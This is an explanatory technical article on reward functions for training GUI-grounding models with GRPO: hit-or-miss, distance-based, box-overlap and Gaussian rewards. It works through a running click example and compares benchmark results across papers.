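# Reward functions for training models to click the right place on a screen: hit, distance, box-overlap and Gaussian rewards

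## How a model learns to click from rewards

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates ordinary software by receiving screenshots and sending back clicks and keystrokes. To click the right place, it has to find the point or region of the screenshot that an instruction refers to, which researchers call GUI (graphical user interface) grounding. Since 2025, many developers have trained models to do this with reinforcement learning. The model tries several answers, a rule called the reward function scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Several different rules seem to describe "click the right place" fairly, but models don't learn the same thing from all of them.

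### The task

The model takes a screenshot and a short instruction, such as "open settings", and outputs text. The Alibaba agents described in *MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) write a single point (x, y). Other models write four numbers for the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box around the target element, and the click goes to the centre of that box.

Each training example has a target box, the labelled rectangle around the element that the model should click. A prediction is a hit if it is a point inside the target box or a box whose centre is inside it, and a miss otherwise. The test script that *Bel* (2026) uses counts a click exactly on the border as a miss, while other definitions count it as a hit.

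One example will serve throughout. The screen is 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high, with coordinates counted from the top left corner. The target box is [950, 480, 1050, 520], a button 100 pixels wide and 40 high that covers about 0.2% of the screen. A model produces four clicks:

| Click | Coordinates | Where it lands | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1000, 500) | at the exact centre | 0 pixels |
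| B | (1045, 515) | inside, near a corner | 47 pixels |
| C | (1060, 500) | 10 pixels outside the right edge | 60 pixels |
| D | (1400, 800) | far away | 500 pixels |

A and B open the settings. C and D do not, although C missed by a hair and D was nowhere near.

### The benchmarks and where scores stand

Most papers on grounding report results on three related test sets, all scored by the percentage of instructions for which the model's click is a hit. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) counts 1,272 instructions in ScreenSpot, across mobile, desktop and web screens. ScreenSpot-v2 has the same number, with errors corrected and labels redone. ScreenSpot-Pro is harder and has 1,581 instructions from professional software such as AutoCAD, Photoshop and MATLAB. Adding up the software list on the *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* gives 604 icon targets and 977 text targets. The screenshots are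 large and the targets are small. In *ScreenSpot Pro Lite*, a 500-item subset, images are about 1,920 to 6,020 pixels wide and no target covers more than about 2% of the image.

When *ScreenSpot-Pro* introduced its benchmark in 2025, the best existing model scored 18.9%. The highest published score in late 2026 is above 90%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 92.7% for the general-purpose model without tools, compared with 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On ScreenSpot-v2, Zhou and colleagues report 96.5% for MAI-UI. Fewer developers still report scores on the original ScreenSpot. An aggregator, LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot* page, lists the open model Qwen3-VL-32B at the top.

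Most experiments on reward functions use smaller models, which are well behind on ScreenSpot-Pro, though recent ones score above 90% on the other two sets. The table adds three of these recent models from autumn 2026, reported in *GroundAnything* (2026), *BiGrounder* (2026) and *Seg2Click* (2026).

| Model | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 92.7% | OpenAI |
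| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 87.3% | OpenAI |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 95.8% | – | – | LLM Stats |
| GroundAnything | – | 95.6% | 76.0% | *GroundAnything* |
| MAI-UI | – | 96.5% | 67.9% | Zhou and colleagues |
| BiGrounder-4B | – | – | 66.6% | *BiGrounder* |
| Seg2Click-9B | 92.1% | 94.1% | 55.2% | *Seg2Click* |

Zooming in on part of the screenshot closes some of the gap between small and large models without training. MAI-UI's score rises from 67.9% to 73.5% when the software crops a window half the width and height of the screenshot around the model's first guess, enlarges it, and prompts the model again. *MHVF* (2026) lists scores of 80.1% for a zooming system with an 8-billion-parameter model and 87.9% for one with GPT-5.5.

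The same model can get very different scores on the same test in different papers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a common starting point for training, scores 13.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro in *Bel* and 25.9% in *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025), a paper on a grounding model of that name. The prompt and the coordinate system can change a score a lot. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) asked models for pixel coordinates, but Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on a scale from 0 to 1000. It scored 3.1%, which rose to 78.1% once the researchers converted its answers. So a lead of a few points over another paper's model is weak evidence for a reward function. Comparisons within one paper, with the same starting model and data, are much stronger evidence.

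Models that score high on ScreenSpot-Pro still miss many finer targets. *PointerBench* includes targets such as the gap between two letters. On its text section, Claude Fable 5 scored 69.6%, while the 32-billion-parameter GTA1 model, which was trained with a hit-or-miss reward, scored 29.6%.

### Why not train on the exact centre?

The older method is supervised fine-tuning. The model sees a screenshot and an instruction, and training raises the probability of the one labelled answer, which for clicking has usually been the centre of the target box. Savarese and colleagues object that this penalises every other point, even though any point inside the element is a valid click. In the example, the label accepts only one of the about 4,000 pixel positions that would open the settings.

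The penalty makes this worse because it doesn't depend on how far a prediction is from the label. *GroundingPI* (2026) trains a model to locate things in images, using 1,000 special coordinate tokens, one for each step of a grid across the image. Its supervised stage uses the ordinary next-token loss with no extra term for geometry. This loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the labelled token, so probability on the coordinates of B, which would be a good click, is penalized as much as probability on those of D. Models that write numbers digit by digit can get some credit for matching leading digits, but that credit depends on spelling rather than distance. For example, 999 and 1000 are one pixel apart but share no digits.

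The centre is always a valid click, and usually the one with the most room for error, so a model that found it every time would score 100%. Centre labels are a problem only for a model that cannot yet do this, because the training does not distinguish its harmless errors from its serious ones.

There is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning works better than supervised training, but it does not quite prove the argument about centres. In *Enhancing Visual Grounding for GUI Agents via Self-Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B both ways on the same 3,018 examples, and the reinforcement-trained version grounded instructions much better. It scored 47.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 38.1% for UI-TARS-72B, a far larger model trained on millions of supervised examples. But their reward also rises towards the centre of the box,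 so the gain cannot come from treating all points in the element as equally good. It may come from training the model on its own answers, or from filtering the training data.

Developers often use both methods. MAI-UI and GroundingPI each go through supervised training and then reinforcement learning, so the second stage starts from a model that already clicks in roughly the right area.

### One step of GRPO

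The usual algorithm for the second stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Older methods of this kind train a second model to estimate how good an answer ought to be. GRPO does without this second model by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing them.

A training step begins with one screenshot and one instruction. The model samples N answers, with some randomness so that they differ; *GroundingPI* uses eight. The reward function then scores each answer. The simplest rule gives 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. If N is four, and answers A and B hit while C and D miss, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

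Next comes the advantage, which turns each reward into a comparison with the group:

*advantage* = (*reward* − *group mean*) / *group standard deviation*

The mean and standard deviation here are both 0.5, so A and B get +1 while C and D get −1. Savarese and colleagues divide by N to compute the standard deviation. GroundingPI uses the sample version, which divides by N − 1 and would give ±0.87 here. Dividing by N − 1 shrinks all advantages in a group by the same factor, without changing their signs or order. If all four rewards are equal, the group is uniform and gives GRPO no learning signal.

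The last part is the update. Training adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. To prevent lurches, GRPO looks at the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, and computes for each answer

min( *ratio* × *advantage*, *clipped ratio* × *advantage* )

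where the clipped ratio cannot leave a narrow band, from 0.8 to 1.2 in GroundingPI's settings. Training maximises the average of this quantity. For click A, with its advantage of +1, there is nothing more to gain once its probability has risen by 20%. For D there is nothing more to gain once its probability has fallen by 20%. If an update makes D *more* likely, though, the minimum picks the unclipped term and the penalty keeps growing. The limit only comes into play when training makes several updates from one batch of answers. With a single update per batch, as in GroundingPI, the ratio is exactly 1 when the algorithm computes the update, and the advantage alone sets how hard each answer gets pushed.

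Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Click C's vertical coordinate is exactly right, but training still lowers the probability of "500" after "1060" because the reward is computed for the whole click. Sampling many answers tends to correct this, since the same "500" gets a positive advantage when it follows a better horizontal coordinate.

### Only the spacing of the rewards matters

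Because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, much of what a designer might tune in a reward has no effect at all. Suppose every reward *r* in a group becomes *ar* + *b*, with *a* positive. The mean *m* becomes *am* + *b*, and the standard deviation *s* becomes *as*. The new advantage is

(*ar* + *b* − *am* − *b*) / *as* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

which is the old one. Paying 10 for a hit and 7 for a miss teaches the model precisely what 1 and 0 teach it. A bonus that every answer receives does nothing, and neither does a reward ten times as large. (Code usually adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the equality is very slightly inexact.)

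What does have an effect is the spacing of the rewards relative to one another. Here are the same four clicks under the hit-or-miss rule and under an invented rule that gives partial credit:

| Click | Hit or miss | Advantage | Partial credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.00 | 1.0 | +1.17 |
| B | 1 | +1.00 | 0.8 | +0.65 |
| C | 0 | −1.00 | 0.4 | −0.39 |
| D | 0 | −1.00 | 0.0 | −1.43 |

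With partial credit, the model learns that a click at the centre is better than one at the corner, and that a near miss is better than a far one. Changing the four scores to 15, 13, 9 and 5 leaves the last column unchanged. If only click C moves, all four advantages change, even though the other three clicks keep their scores.

This freedom to rescale applies only to the total reward. Many recipes add up several parts. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, combine the reward for a hit with a format reward, which checks that the answer has the required form. Doubling only one part can change the relative spacing of the totals, so the choice of weights matters.

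Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to guide learning towards a goal whose own signal is too rare or too coarse. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), traces the practice to the sparse success-or-failure signals that GUI tasks provide, which lead developers to add denser ones. For clicking, the shaped rewards measure the distance to the target, the overlap between a predicted box and the target box, or the fit between bell-shaped curves laid over the two boxes. The benchmarks still count only hits, so developers who give partial credit are assuming that a model that learns to click closer to the target will also learn to click inside it.

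## Scoring a click as hit or miss

The simplest reward for a click is the test that the benchmarks use. For a predicted point (*x*, *y*) and a target box with left, top, right and bottom edges *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂ and *y*₂,

*reward* = 1 if *x*₁ ≤ *x* ≤ *x*₂ and *y*₁ ≤ *y* ≤ *y*₂, and 0 otherwise.

This is the binary hit reward, also called the point-in-box reward. As in the earlier table, clicks A, B, C and D score 1, 1, 0 and 0, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore discourages the 10-pixel miss as strongly as the 500-pixel one.

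### Who uses it and why

Before 2025, researchers who used reinforcement learning to train models to locate things in images usually rewarded the overlap between the predicted box and the labelled one. In *UI-R1*, Lu, Chai and colleagues (2025) switched to the hit reward for clicks because an agent has to perform the right action, not outline the element. They also gave points for the right type of action and the right format. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on only 136 phone examples, 101 of them clicks. The click examples came from the phone part of ScreenSpot, so the desktop and web parts are the fairer test. The score on those parts rose by about 22 points, and the score on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 11.8% to 17.8%.

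Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same rule soon afterwards in *GUI-R1*. They wanted rewards that a program could check on any platform, so that one set of rules could both select the training data and score the model's answers.

Savarese and colleagues object to centre labels, so they trained their GTA1 models with the hit reward alone. These models output coordinates without reasoning first. About 250 training steps raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score of their 32-billion-parameter model from 55.3%, the score of its starting model, OpenCUA-32B, to 63.6%. They had also cleaned the training data, which may explain some of the gain.

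Later papers give similar reasons for using the hit reward. *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence along with each click, and scores the click itself with the hit reward because that reward matches the criterion for success. Zhou and colleagues chose the hit reward for MAI-UI because it is simple and did about as well as dense rewards in their experiments. In *POINTS-GUI-G*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a click is much easier to check than a proof or open-ended writing. *BiGrounder* uses the hit reward alone when the model only has to output a point, since there is no action type to check. When the model has to output a full action, the right action type earns 0.1, and a hit earns another 0.9 only if the action type is right.

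Most of these reasons are about what a high score means. A model that gets the full reward every time would also score 100% on a benchmark with accurate labels. Those reasons don't cover how fast a model can learn from the reward, which is the hit reward's main weakness.

### When all the answers score the same

GRPO learns nothing from a uniform group, and a reward with only two values produces many of them. Suppose each sampled answer to a prompt hits with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *N* answers hit with probability *p*ᴺ, and all of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so

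*probability of a uniform group* = *p*ᴺ + (1 − *p*)ᴺ

| Hit rate on the prompt | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 25% or 75% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |

GTA1, UI-R1 and POINTS-GUI-G all use eight samples per prompt. With eight samples, about two groups in three are wasted when the model hits the target 5% of the time, and fewer than one in a hundred when it hits half the time.

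*Prism-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training robot-control models, uses the formula to show that training needs on average *N* / (1 − *p*ᴺ − (1 − *p*)ᴺ) answers to get one group with both a success and a failure. With groups of eight, that is about 8 answers at a hit rate of 50%, 14 at 10%, 24 at 5% and 104 at 1%. Sampling one answer at a time until both outcomes appear takes fewer answers, but not many fewer when hits are rare. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number as 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1, or about 10 answers at a hit rate of 10% and 100 at 1%.

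A hit gets a larger advantage when hits are rare. *sGPO* (2026) shows that with *n* successes in a group of *N*, each success has an advantage of √((*N* − *n*)/*n*). A single hit among eight answers therefore gets +2.65, while each of the seven misses gets −0.38. A weak model learns a lot from an occasional hit, but this doesn't make up for all the groups without one. With eight samples, the average size of an advantage is about 0.93 at a hit rate of 50% and 0.23 at 5%, including the zeros from groups where every answer hits or every answer misses. *Learning on the Job* (2025) derives the same pattern for very large groups, where the average peaks at a success rate of exactly 50%.

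A uniform group mostly wastes computing time and doesn't teach the model anything false. The exception is when training includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model's output probabilities. The penalty is then the only term left in a uniform group's update, so it pulls the model back towards the starting model.

Uniform groups can also become more common as training goes on, because the model gives more consistent answers. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a phone agent and found that the share of advantages very close to zero rose from 14% early in training to 48% later. This is only indirect evidence about the hit reward, because their clicks earned partial credit based on distance, and the rewards they found closest to all-or-nothing were for actions such as pressing the back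 button.

### Where this matters

The same model can have too few hits on one kind of target and too many on another. Lu and colleagues report the hit rates below for Qwen2.5-VL-3B before any training. The last column gives the formula's result for each rate, assuming that sampled answers hit as often as the test answers did.

| Targets | Hit rate | Uniform groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot, text on phones | 90.5% | at least 45% |
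| ScreenSpot, text on web pages | 60.0% | at least 2% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, icons in scientific software | 7.3% | at least 55% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, icons in creative software | 1.4% | at least 89% |

The figures are minimums because prompts within a category differ in difficulty, which can only raise the share of uniform groups. In the extreme case, a model that always solves half its prompts and never solves the other half has a hit rate of 50%, yet every group is uniform.

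Small targets produce more uniform groups even if the model's aim is no worse. Suppose its clicks scatter around the centre of the target in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 30 pixels in each direction. On the 100 × 40 settings button, about 45% of clicks hit and 1% of groups of eight are uniform. On a 16 × 16 icon, about 4% hit and 70% of groups are uniform. Nearly all of these are groups of eight misses, in which a click just outside the icon earns the same reward as one on the other side of the screen.

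Hit-or-miss scoring also gives nearly all answers the same score when the model nearly always solves a prompt. Partly for this reason, *WinDOM* (2026), which trains small grounding models, uses a reward that peaks at the centre of the target, so eight answers that all hit still get different scores.

So the weakness matters for weak starting models, tiny targets and prompts that are nearly always solved. If the model hits between a quarter and three quarters of the time on each prompt, at most 10% of groups of eight are all hits or all misses, so this weakness is little reason to change the reward. Developers often drop prompts that the starting model always or never solves, as Luo and colleagues did after sampling ten answers to each.

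### Edge or centre

The hit reward also doesn't distinguish between clicks inside the button. Click A is at the exact centre of the button and click B is 5 pixels from two of its edges, but both score 1.

Both clicks open the settings and the benchmarks count both as correct, which is an argument for rewarding them equally. If all eight clicks in a group hit, a reward that favoured the centre would make the outermost ones less likely, although nothing is wrong with them. Part of the training would then go toward a difference that no user would notice.

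The case against is that B has very little room for error. It misses if it moves 6 pixels right or down, while A can move 50 pixels sideways or 20 pixels up or down and still hit. Errors of a few pixels are easy to make. The model in *WinDOM*, for instance, writes each coordinate as a whole number from 0 to 1000, so changing the horizontal coordinate by 1 moves the click almost 2 pixels on the example screen and almost 4 on a screen 3,840 pixels wide.

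In practice the hit reward somewhat favours the centre, because the model's clicks vary. If they scatter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, a model that aims at A hits about 95% of the time and one that aims at B about 48%. Clicks that hit are on average closer to the centre than clicks that miss, so training moves the aim inwards. But once the scatter has shrunk to 1 pixel, both models hit almost every time, all the clicks in a group earn the same reward, and training no longer moves the aim of the model that aims at B. Its narrow margin could still cause misses on an unfamiliar screen, where its clicks are likely to scatter more.

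The prompt can also encourage clicks near the centre of an element. Savarese and colleagues prompt the 7-billion-parameter GTA1 model to return the element's centre, although their reward accepts any point inside the element.

### Does adding a box reward help?

One way to give hits different scores is to ask the model for a box as well and add a reward for how well the box fits the element. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Savarese and colleagues tested this later in their paper, along with a format reward that makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, ScreenSpot-v2 and OSWorld-G, a benchmark of Linux screens.

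| Reward | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-v2 | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 50.1% | 92.4% | 67.7% |
| Hit + format | 46.9% | 93.2% | 67.0% |
| Hit + IoU | 42.2% | 89.2% | 59.2% |
| Hit + IoU + format | 44.5% | 89.3% | 59.9% |

The box reward lowered the score on all three benchmarks, with or without the format reward. When added to the hit reward alone, it reduced the score by 7.9 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and 8.5 points on OSWorld-G.

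A likely reason is that the box reward favours accurate boxes, which a click doesn't need. Suppose two answers both hit, but the first has a box with an IoU of 0.9 and the second has one with an IoU of 0.3. If the hit and box rewards count equally, the totals are 1.9 and 1.3, so training favours the first answer even though the clicks are equally good. The result also suggests that reducing the number of uniform groups isn't enough to improve a model. An IoU reward should leave far fewer of them, because it gives different scores to answers that would otherwise tie, but the model still got worse.

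The experiment has one result per combination. It also doesn't vary the weight of the box reward, so a smaller weight might do less harm. Some developers still combine point and box rewards. *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026), for example, trains its model on a weighted average of the two.

### When the label is wrong

The hit reward relies entirely on the target box. If the box is in the wrong place, a click on the real button can score 0 and a click on empty space can score 1. Such errors are common enough that GTA1 screens for them. It explains that labels for desktop and web screenshots usually come from accessibility tools or the page's HTML, and that animations, timing and slow rendering can leave the box out of line with what is visible on screen.

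Their filter runs OmniParser, a program that detects interface elements in an image, on each screenshot. It discards the example if no detected element overlaps the label with an IoU of at least 0.3. They show examples of removed labels, but don't report how a model performs without the filter.

A threshold of 0.3 catches only large errors. If the label for the settings button were 50 pixels too far to the right, half of it would still cover the button. The two boxes would share 2,000 of the 6,000 square pixels they cover together, which gives an IoU of 0.33, so the example would stay in the training set. Click C, which misses the real button, would score 1, and every click in the left half of the button would score 0. The filter also can't detect a label that fits neatly around the wrong element.

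Zhao and colleagues use OmniParser too, but measure how much of the label's area the detected elements cover. This keeps small, accurate labels that an IoU filter might discard because they lie inside a much larger detected element. For example, a label that fills a quarter of a detected panel has an IoU of 0.25 with the panel, but the panel covers the whole label.

Even an accurate box can be too strict, because a click outside it may do the same thing. Some newer rewards accept any click with the right effect (see "Testing one reward against another"). The instruction can also be wrong, and neither filter checks for that. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 23% of instructions in open grounding datasets have quality problems. If an instruction describes a different element from the one in the target box, a model that follows it correctly scores 0.

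## Giving partial credit for distance

A distance reward falls as the click gets farther from the target, so a 10-pixel miss earns more than a 500-pixel one. It helps most on prompts where every sampled click misses, because the hit reward then gives the model nothing to learn from. Drawing more samples doesn't always produce a hit. In *FDC-Ground*, Zeng, Li and colleagues drew 32 answers per prompt from two Qwen2.5-VL models, and about 27% of prompts had no hit with the 3-billion-parameter model and 22% with the 7-billion one.

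Anyone who designs such a reward has four choices to make:

- whether to measure from the centre of the target box or from its nearest edge
- whether to scale the distance by the screen, by the target, or not at all
- how fast the credit falls
- whether a hit earns a bonus on top.

### Squared decay across the screen

For their model SE-GUI, Yuan and colleagues measure from the centre of the target, (*c*ₓ, *c*ᵧ), in fractions of the screen's width *W* and height *H*:

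*d* = √( ((*x* − *c*ₓ)/*W*)² + ((*y* − *c*ᵧ)/*H*)² )

They divide this by *d*max, the same distance from the centre of the target to the farthest corner of the screen. Then

*reward* = (1 − *d*/*d*max)², plus 1 for a hit.

Click B is 45 pixels right of the centre and 15 below it, or 0.023 of the screen's width and 0.014 of its height, so *d* is 0.027. The farthest corner, the bottom left, is at 0.748. The squared part is therefore (1 − 0.036)² = 0.93, and the bonus brings it to 1.93. Click A gets 2.00. Click C, the 10-pixel miss, now gets 0.92, about three times the 0.29 for D, the 500-pixel miss.

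Because width and height are divided out separately, a vertical error on a 1920 × 1080 screen counts about 1.8 times as much as a horizontal error of the same number of pixels. This suits buttons and text fields that are wider than they are tall, but the ratio depends on the screen, so it is the same for a tall, narrow scroll bar.

SE-GUI's released code reportedly uses 1 − (*d*/*d*max)² instead of the paper's (1 − *d*/*d*max)². The paper's curve is steepest at the centre of the target and flattens far away, while the code's is flat at the centre and steepest far away. With the code's formula, the four clicks score 2.00, 2.00, 1.00 and 0.78, and the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.07 to about 0.001. The choice of formula also affects what a model learns when it is unsure which of two elements to click (see "Checking whether the reward favours wrong clicks"). Anyone who reuses the reward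 should check which version they have.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so even a small gap in reward, such as the 0.07 between A and B, can become a large gap in advantage. Suppose four clicks all hit the settings button, at 0, 5, 10 and 15 pixels to the right of its centre. Their SE-GUI rewards lie between 1.98 and 2.00, but their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The last click is still 35 pixels inside the right edge, yet training discourages it almost as strongly as D, whose advantage is −1.39 in the group of A, B, C and D.

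An experiment by Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that this division can seriously harm training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models of both sizes on a reward modelled on SE-GUI's and changed only how they computed advantages. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other answers but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. TailRL, their own method, gives extra weight to rare high rewards. RLOO and TailRL reached similar single-click accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro. GRPO did far worse. A single click from the TailRL model was more likely to hit than at least one of 1,024 clicks from the GRPO model. The division is the most obvious explanation, since it is the main difference between GRPO and RLOO. But it also changes the overall size of the updates, and all three methods used the same training settings, so a different learning rate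 might have narrowed the gap.

### Screen fractions or pixels

Zeng and colleagues object to scaling by the screen. Their own reward measures the distance *d* from the centre in pixels:

*reward* = (1 − *d*/*D*) × *e*^(−0.004*d*), plus 0.5 for a hit,

where *D* is the screen's diagonal, about 2,203 pixels in the example. The exponential factor halves every 173 pixels. Clicks A to D score 1.50, 1.31, 0.77 and 0.10, so credit falls off much faster than in SE-GUI.

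They compare the two rewards for an error of 300 pixels. As the maximum distance grows from 1,000 to 3,000 pixels, SE-GUI's squared term rises from (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 to (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, so the same error gets a much higher reward on the larger screen. Their own reward rises only from 0.21 to 0.27. The increase comes entirely from the first factor, since the exponential is 0.30 on any screen.

This matters less than it seems, because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt and screenshot. For three misses at 60, 300 and 500 pixels, the squared decay gives advantages of +1.31, −0.20 and −1.11 with a maximum distance of 1,000 pixels, and +1.27, −0.11 and −1.17 with a maximum of 3,000. The larger maximum raises all three scores, but the model learns almost the same thing.

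The screen's size does matter in groups that contain both hits and misses. As the maximum distance grows, the gap in credit between the 60-pixel miss and the 500-pixel miss shrinks from 0.63 to 0.27, while the bonus for a hit stays at 1. SE-GUI's reward therefore behaves more like the plain hit reward on large screens.

Measuring distance in pixels has the opposite problem. A larger screenshot may show more content at the same size, or the same content with more pixels. The table shows click C in both cases, with the button at the same relative position on the screen.

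| Screen | Button | Distance of C from centre | SE-GUI | FDC-Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 100 × 40 | 60 pixels | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 3840 × 2160, more content | 100 × 40 | 60 pixels | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 3840 × 2160, same content, sharper | 200 × 80 | 120 pixels | 0.92 | 0.60 |

Zeng and colleagues' reward is stable when the screen shows more content but not when it is sharper, and the reverse is true of SE-GUI's reward. A training set that mixes phones, laptops and large monitors varies in both ways, so neither reward is stable across it.

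Their own test gives little support to the scaling argument. On ScreenSpot, training with a squared decay scored 85.5% and training with their exponential decay scored 85.9%, a difference of about five instructions out of 1,272. The exponential decay scored higher on web pages (84.6% against 82.6%) but lower on desktop screens (82.0% against 83.5%). They had added high-resolution desktop examples to the training data, so any advantage on large screens should have shown up there.

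Both rewards also ignore the size of the target. A click 20 pixels to the right of the centre of a 16 × 16 icon misses by 12 pixels, while the same error on a panel 400 pixels wide is close to a perfect click. The distance part of Zeng and colleagues' reward is 0.91 in both cases, so only the bonus differs. That part halves at an error of about 155 pixels, more than 19 times the distance from the icon's centre to its edge. The reward is therefore nearly flat around small icons, which are the hard cases on ScreenSpot-Pro.

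### Scaling by the target

In *UI-AGILE*, Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025) scale by the target instead. They divide the horizontal error by half the box's width and the vertical error by half its height, and take the larger of the two:

*d* = max( |*x* − *c*ₓ| / *half-width*, |*y* − *c*ᵧ| / *half-height* )

This is a Chebyshev distance, which is 0 at the centre and exactly 1 everywhere on the border. The reward is

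1 + *e*^(−4*d*²) for a hit, and 0 for a miss.

For click B, the two ratios are 45/50 = 0.9 and 15/20 = 0.75, so *d* is 0.9 and the reward is 1.04, compared with 2.00 for click A.

Points with equal scores form rectangles with the same proportions as the target. A click 20 pixels above the centre of the settings button is on its top edge and earns 1.02, while a click 20 pixels to the right of the centre is well inside and earns 1.53. A reward based on straight-line distance in pixels would give both clicks the same score. The reward doesn't depend on the screen, so it also stays the same when the screen is sharper or shows more content.

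However, C and D both earn 0, because this reward gives partial credit only among hits. If all eight answers in a group miss, they still earn the same reward. Lian and colleagues make the task easier for those groups. When every answer misses, the training software crops the screenshot to 60% of its width and height and samples again, for up to four attempts in total. On the example screen, the images would be 1920, 1152, 691 and 415 pixels wide. Always centring the crop on the target would teach the model to click the middle of the image, so the software picks the crop at random from a set of windows that contain the whole target.

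Many training examples needed cropping. Each training step used two examples, and during the first pass through the data, both had a hit at the first attempt in only 61.8% of steps. Without cropping, the model would therefore have learned nothing from between 19.1% and 38.2% of examples.

Removing the cut-off from this formula would not be enough to give misses useful partial credit, because the bell-shaped term decays too fast. It is 0.003 at C (*d* = 1.2) and effectively zero at D (*d* = 15). Scaling distance by the target's size makes the reward precise near the element, but a click 60 pixels from a small icon then gets no usable signal unless the decay is much slower. Rewards that place a bell curve over the target and extend it to misses face the same trade-off (see "Using Gaussian point and coverage rewards").

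Lian and colleagues prefer central clicks for a practical reason that the benchmarks don't capture. At test time they split a large screenshot into four overlapping parts and get one click from each. They then cut out a small image around each click and use a second model to choose the one that matches the instruction. If a click lands on a button's edge instead of its centre, the image shows only half the button, along with whatever is next to it.

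### From the centre or from the edge

The rewards so far favour the centre of the target. Measuring to the nearest edge of the box removes that preference, because the distance is zero anywhere inside. The horizontal part is

Δ*x* = max( *x*₁ − *x*, 0, *x* − *x*₂ ),

the vertical part Δ*y* works the same way, and the distance is √(Δ*x*² + Δ*y*²). It is 0 for A and B, 10 pixels for C and 448 pixels for D.

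Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-C²*, define this distance when they rate how difficult each training example is. Their click reward uses the same symbol, *d*(*p*, *b*), for the distance between click *p* and target box *b*:

*click reward* = 0.6 for a hit + 0.4 × *e*^(−2(*d*/*σ*)²)

Here *σ* is a length that depends on the target box, but the paper gives no formula for it. The paper also doesn't explicitly define *d* here as the distance to the edge, and whether it is makes a large difference. The table uses half the box's diagonal, about 54 pixels, for *σ*, only for illustration.

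| Click | Distance to the edge | Distance to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the reward is based on distance to the edge, B earns as much as A, which fits the benchmarks because they also treat all hits alike. C earns nearly all the partial credit available. When the reward is based on distance to the centre, B loses a third of its reward and C earns hardly more than D.

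If the reward measures distance to the target's edge, eight hits again all get the same reward, so training does not move them away from a risky edge. Li and colleagues partly avoid this by also asking the model for a box and rewarding its overlap with the target. They give the click reward a weight of 0.6, the box reward 0.3 and the format reward 0.1. Small changes to the balance between click and box made little difference. The original weights gave 46.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 45.7% when they moved 0.1 from the click to the box and 46.1% when they moved 0.1 the other way. They did not vary the 0.6 and 0.4 weights inside the click reward, so it is unknown how much its distance part helps.

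Li and colleagues' choice of data also limits how much the distance part of the reward can help. They kept only prompts on which the starting model both hit and missed at least once in eight tries. This removed the prompts it missed all eight times, where partial credit should help most. They list this as a limitation and suggest that including those harder examples might improve accuracy further.

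GUI-C² also uses partial credit to measure whether each zoom helped, since the model can zoom in up to twice and click again. Li and colleagues take the click reward at each stage, add half of any improvement over the best earlier stage, and subtract 0.8 times any drop below that stage. With the edge-based scores in the table, a model that clicks at C and then at A gets 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.63 = 1.31 for the second click, while a model that goes from A to C gets 0.37 − 0.8 × 0.63 = −0.13. A plain hit reward could not give any credit for a zoom that moved the click from D to C.

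### How large the bonus for a hit should be

Without a bonus for landing inside the target, a distance reward gives a click just outside the button's border almost the same reward as one just inside.

If the bonus for a hit is large enough, every hit scores higher than every miss. In SE-GUI, the distance part lies between 0 and 1 and the bonus is 1, so no miss can score as high as a hit. In GUI-C², a hit earns at least 0.6 from the click reward and a miss at most 0.4.

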